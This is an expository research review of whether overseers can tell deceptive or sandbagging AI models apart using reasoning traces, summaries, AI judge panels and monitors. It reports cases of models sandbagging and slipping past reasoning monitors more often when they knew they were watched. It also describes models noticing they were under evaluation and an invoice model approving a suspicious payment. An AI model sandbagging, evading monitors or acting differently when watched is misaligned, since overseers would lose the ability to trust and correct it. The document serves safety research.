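If each version depends only on the one before, a step can erase differences between traces, but no later step can restore them. Suppose the invoice model writes in one trace that a supplier code looks odd but it will approve the invoice anyway, and in another that everything looks normal. If both summaries read "checked and approved", someone who sees only those can't tell the traces apart. Li and colleagues argue that differences are lost at levels III and IV but didn't test this, because their experiments covered only internal states and raw traces.

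Even complete access isn't enough if the overseer can't use it. Li and colleagues asked a panel of three AI judges to grade analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's 59 analyses, the panel's verdict was exactly right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, the panel labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The information it had was of some use, since two people agreed moderately well when one of them worked from exactly the same information. In Mahran's terms, being able to distinguish two things is necessary but not sufficient for judging them correctly.

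In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked a monitor to detect when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The overseer therefore didn't need the trace to distinguish those cases.

The model also writes the trace, so it may be able to shape what the trace shows. Mahran cites tests by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) in which prompts told models to sandbag while an AI monitor read their reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it, and 16–36% when they did. The monitor still caught most of the attempts, perhaps because the models knew it was reading but not what it checked.

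### Can refinement keep pace with the models?

Pessimists can point out that there may be no overseer able to make finer distinctions when testing the most capable model, and that the outputs of later Claude models more often mentioned that AISI was testing them. Optimists can reply that several observers together may distinguish more than any one of them. An overseer can also add noise, retrain the model or compare versions, and the model doesn't fully control any of these.

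Part of the disagreement depends on what the overseer needs. She can detect leaks with a traffic monitor that the model can't influence, even if she can't perceive everything the model perceives. But she does have to keep up with the model's perception if she wants to argue that it can't recognise the trigger. Refinement is therefore more promising for harms that she can name and measure at the output than for claims that a model lacks some ability.

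Mahran proposes a direct test of the dispute. Researchers would take a model that imitates a weaker one and separately vary how hard they work to draw out its abilities and how finely the overseer can distinguish its replies. He predicts that working harder to draw out abilities won't improve detection unless it breaks the imitation, while finer distinctions can improve it if the imitation is inexact. He also predicts that under noise, a sandbagging model returns to the specific replies it would give if it had no reason to underperform, not merely to a similar score. If its score rose but those replies didn't return, his explanation of the noise results would be wrong.

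To find out whether overseers are getting better or worse at detecting differences, researchers would have to plant comparable behaviours in successive generations of models and have auditors examine each generation with the best tools of its time. They would also have to include honest models and models that are weak without pretending to be, so that they could count false alarms as well as misses. So far, auditors have classified one model in five correctly and found clues to at least a third of 52 planted beliefs. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't establish a trend.
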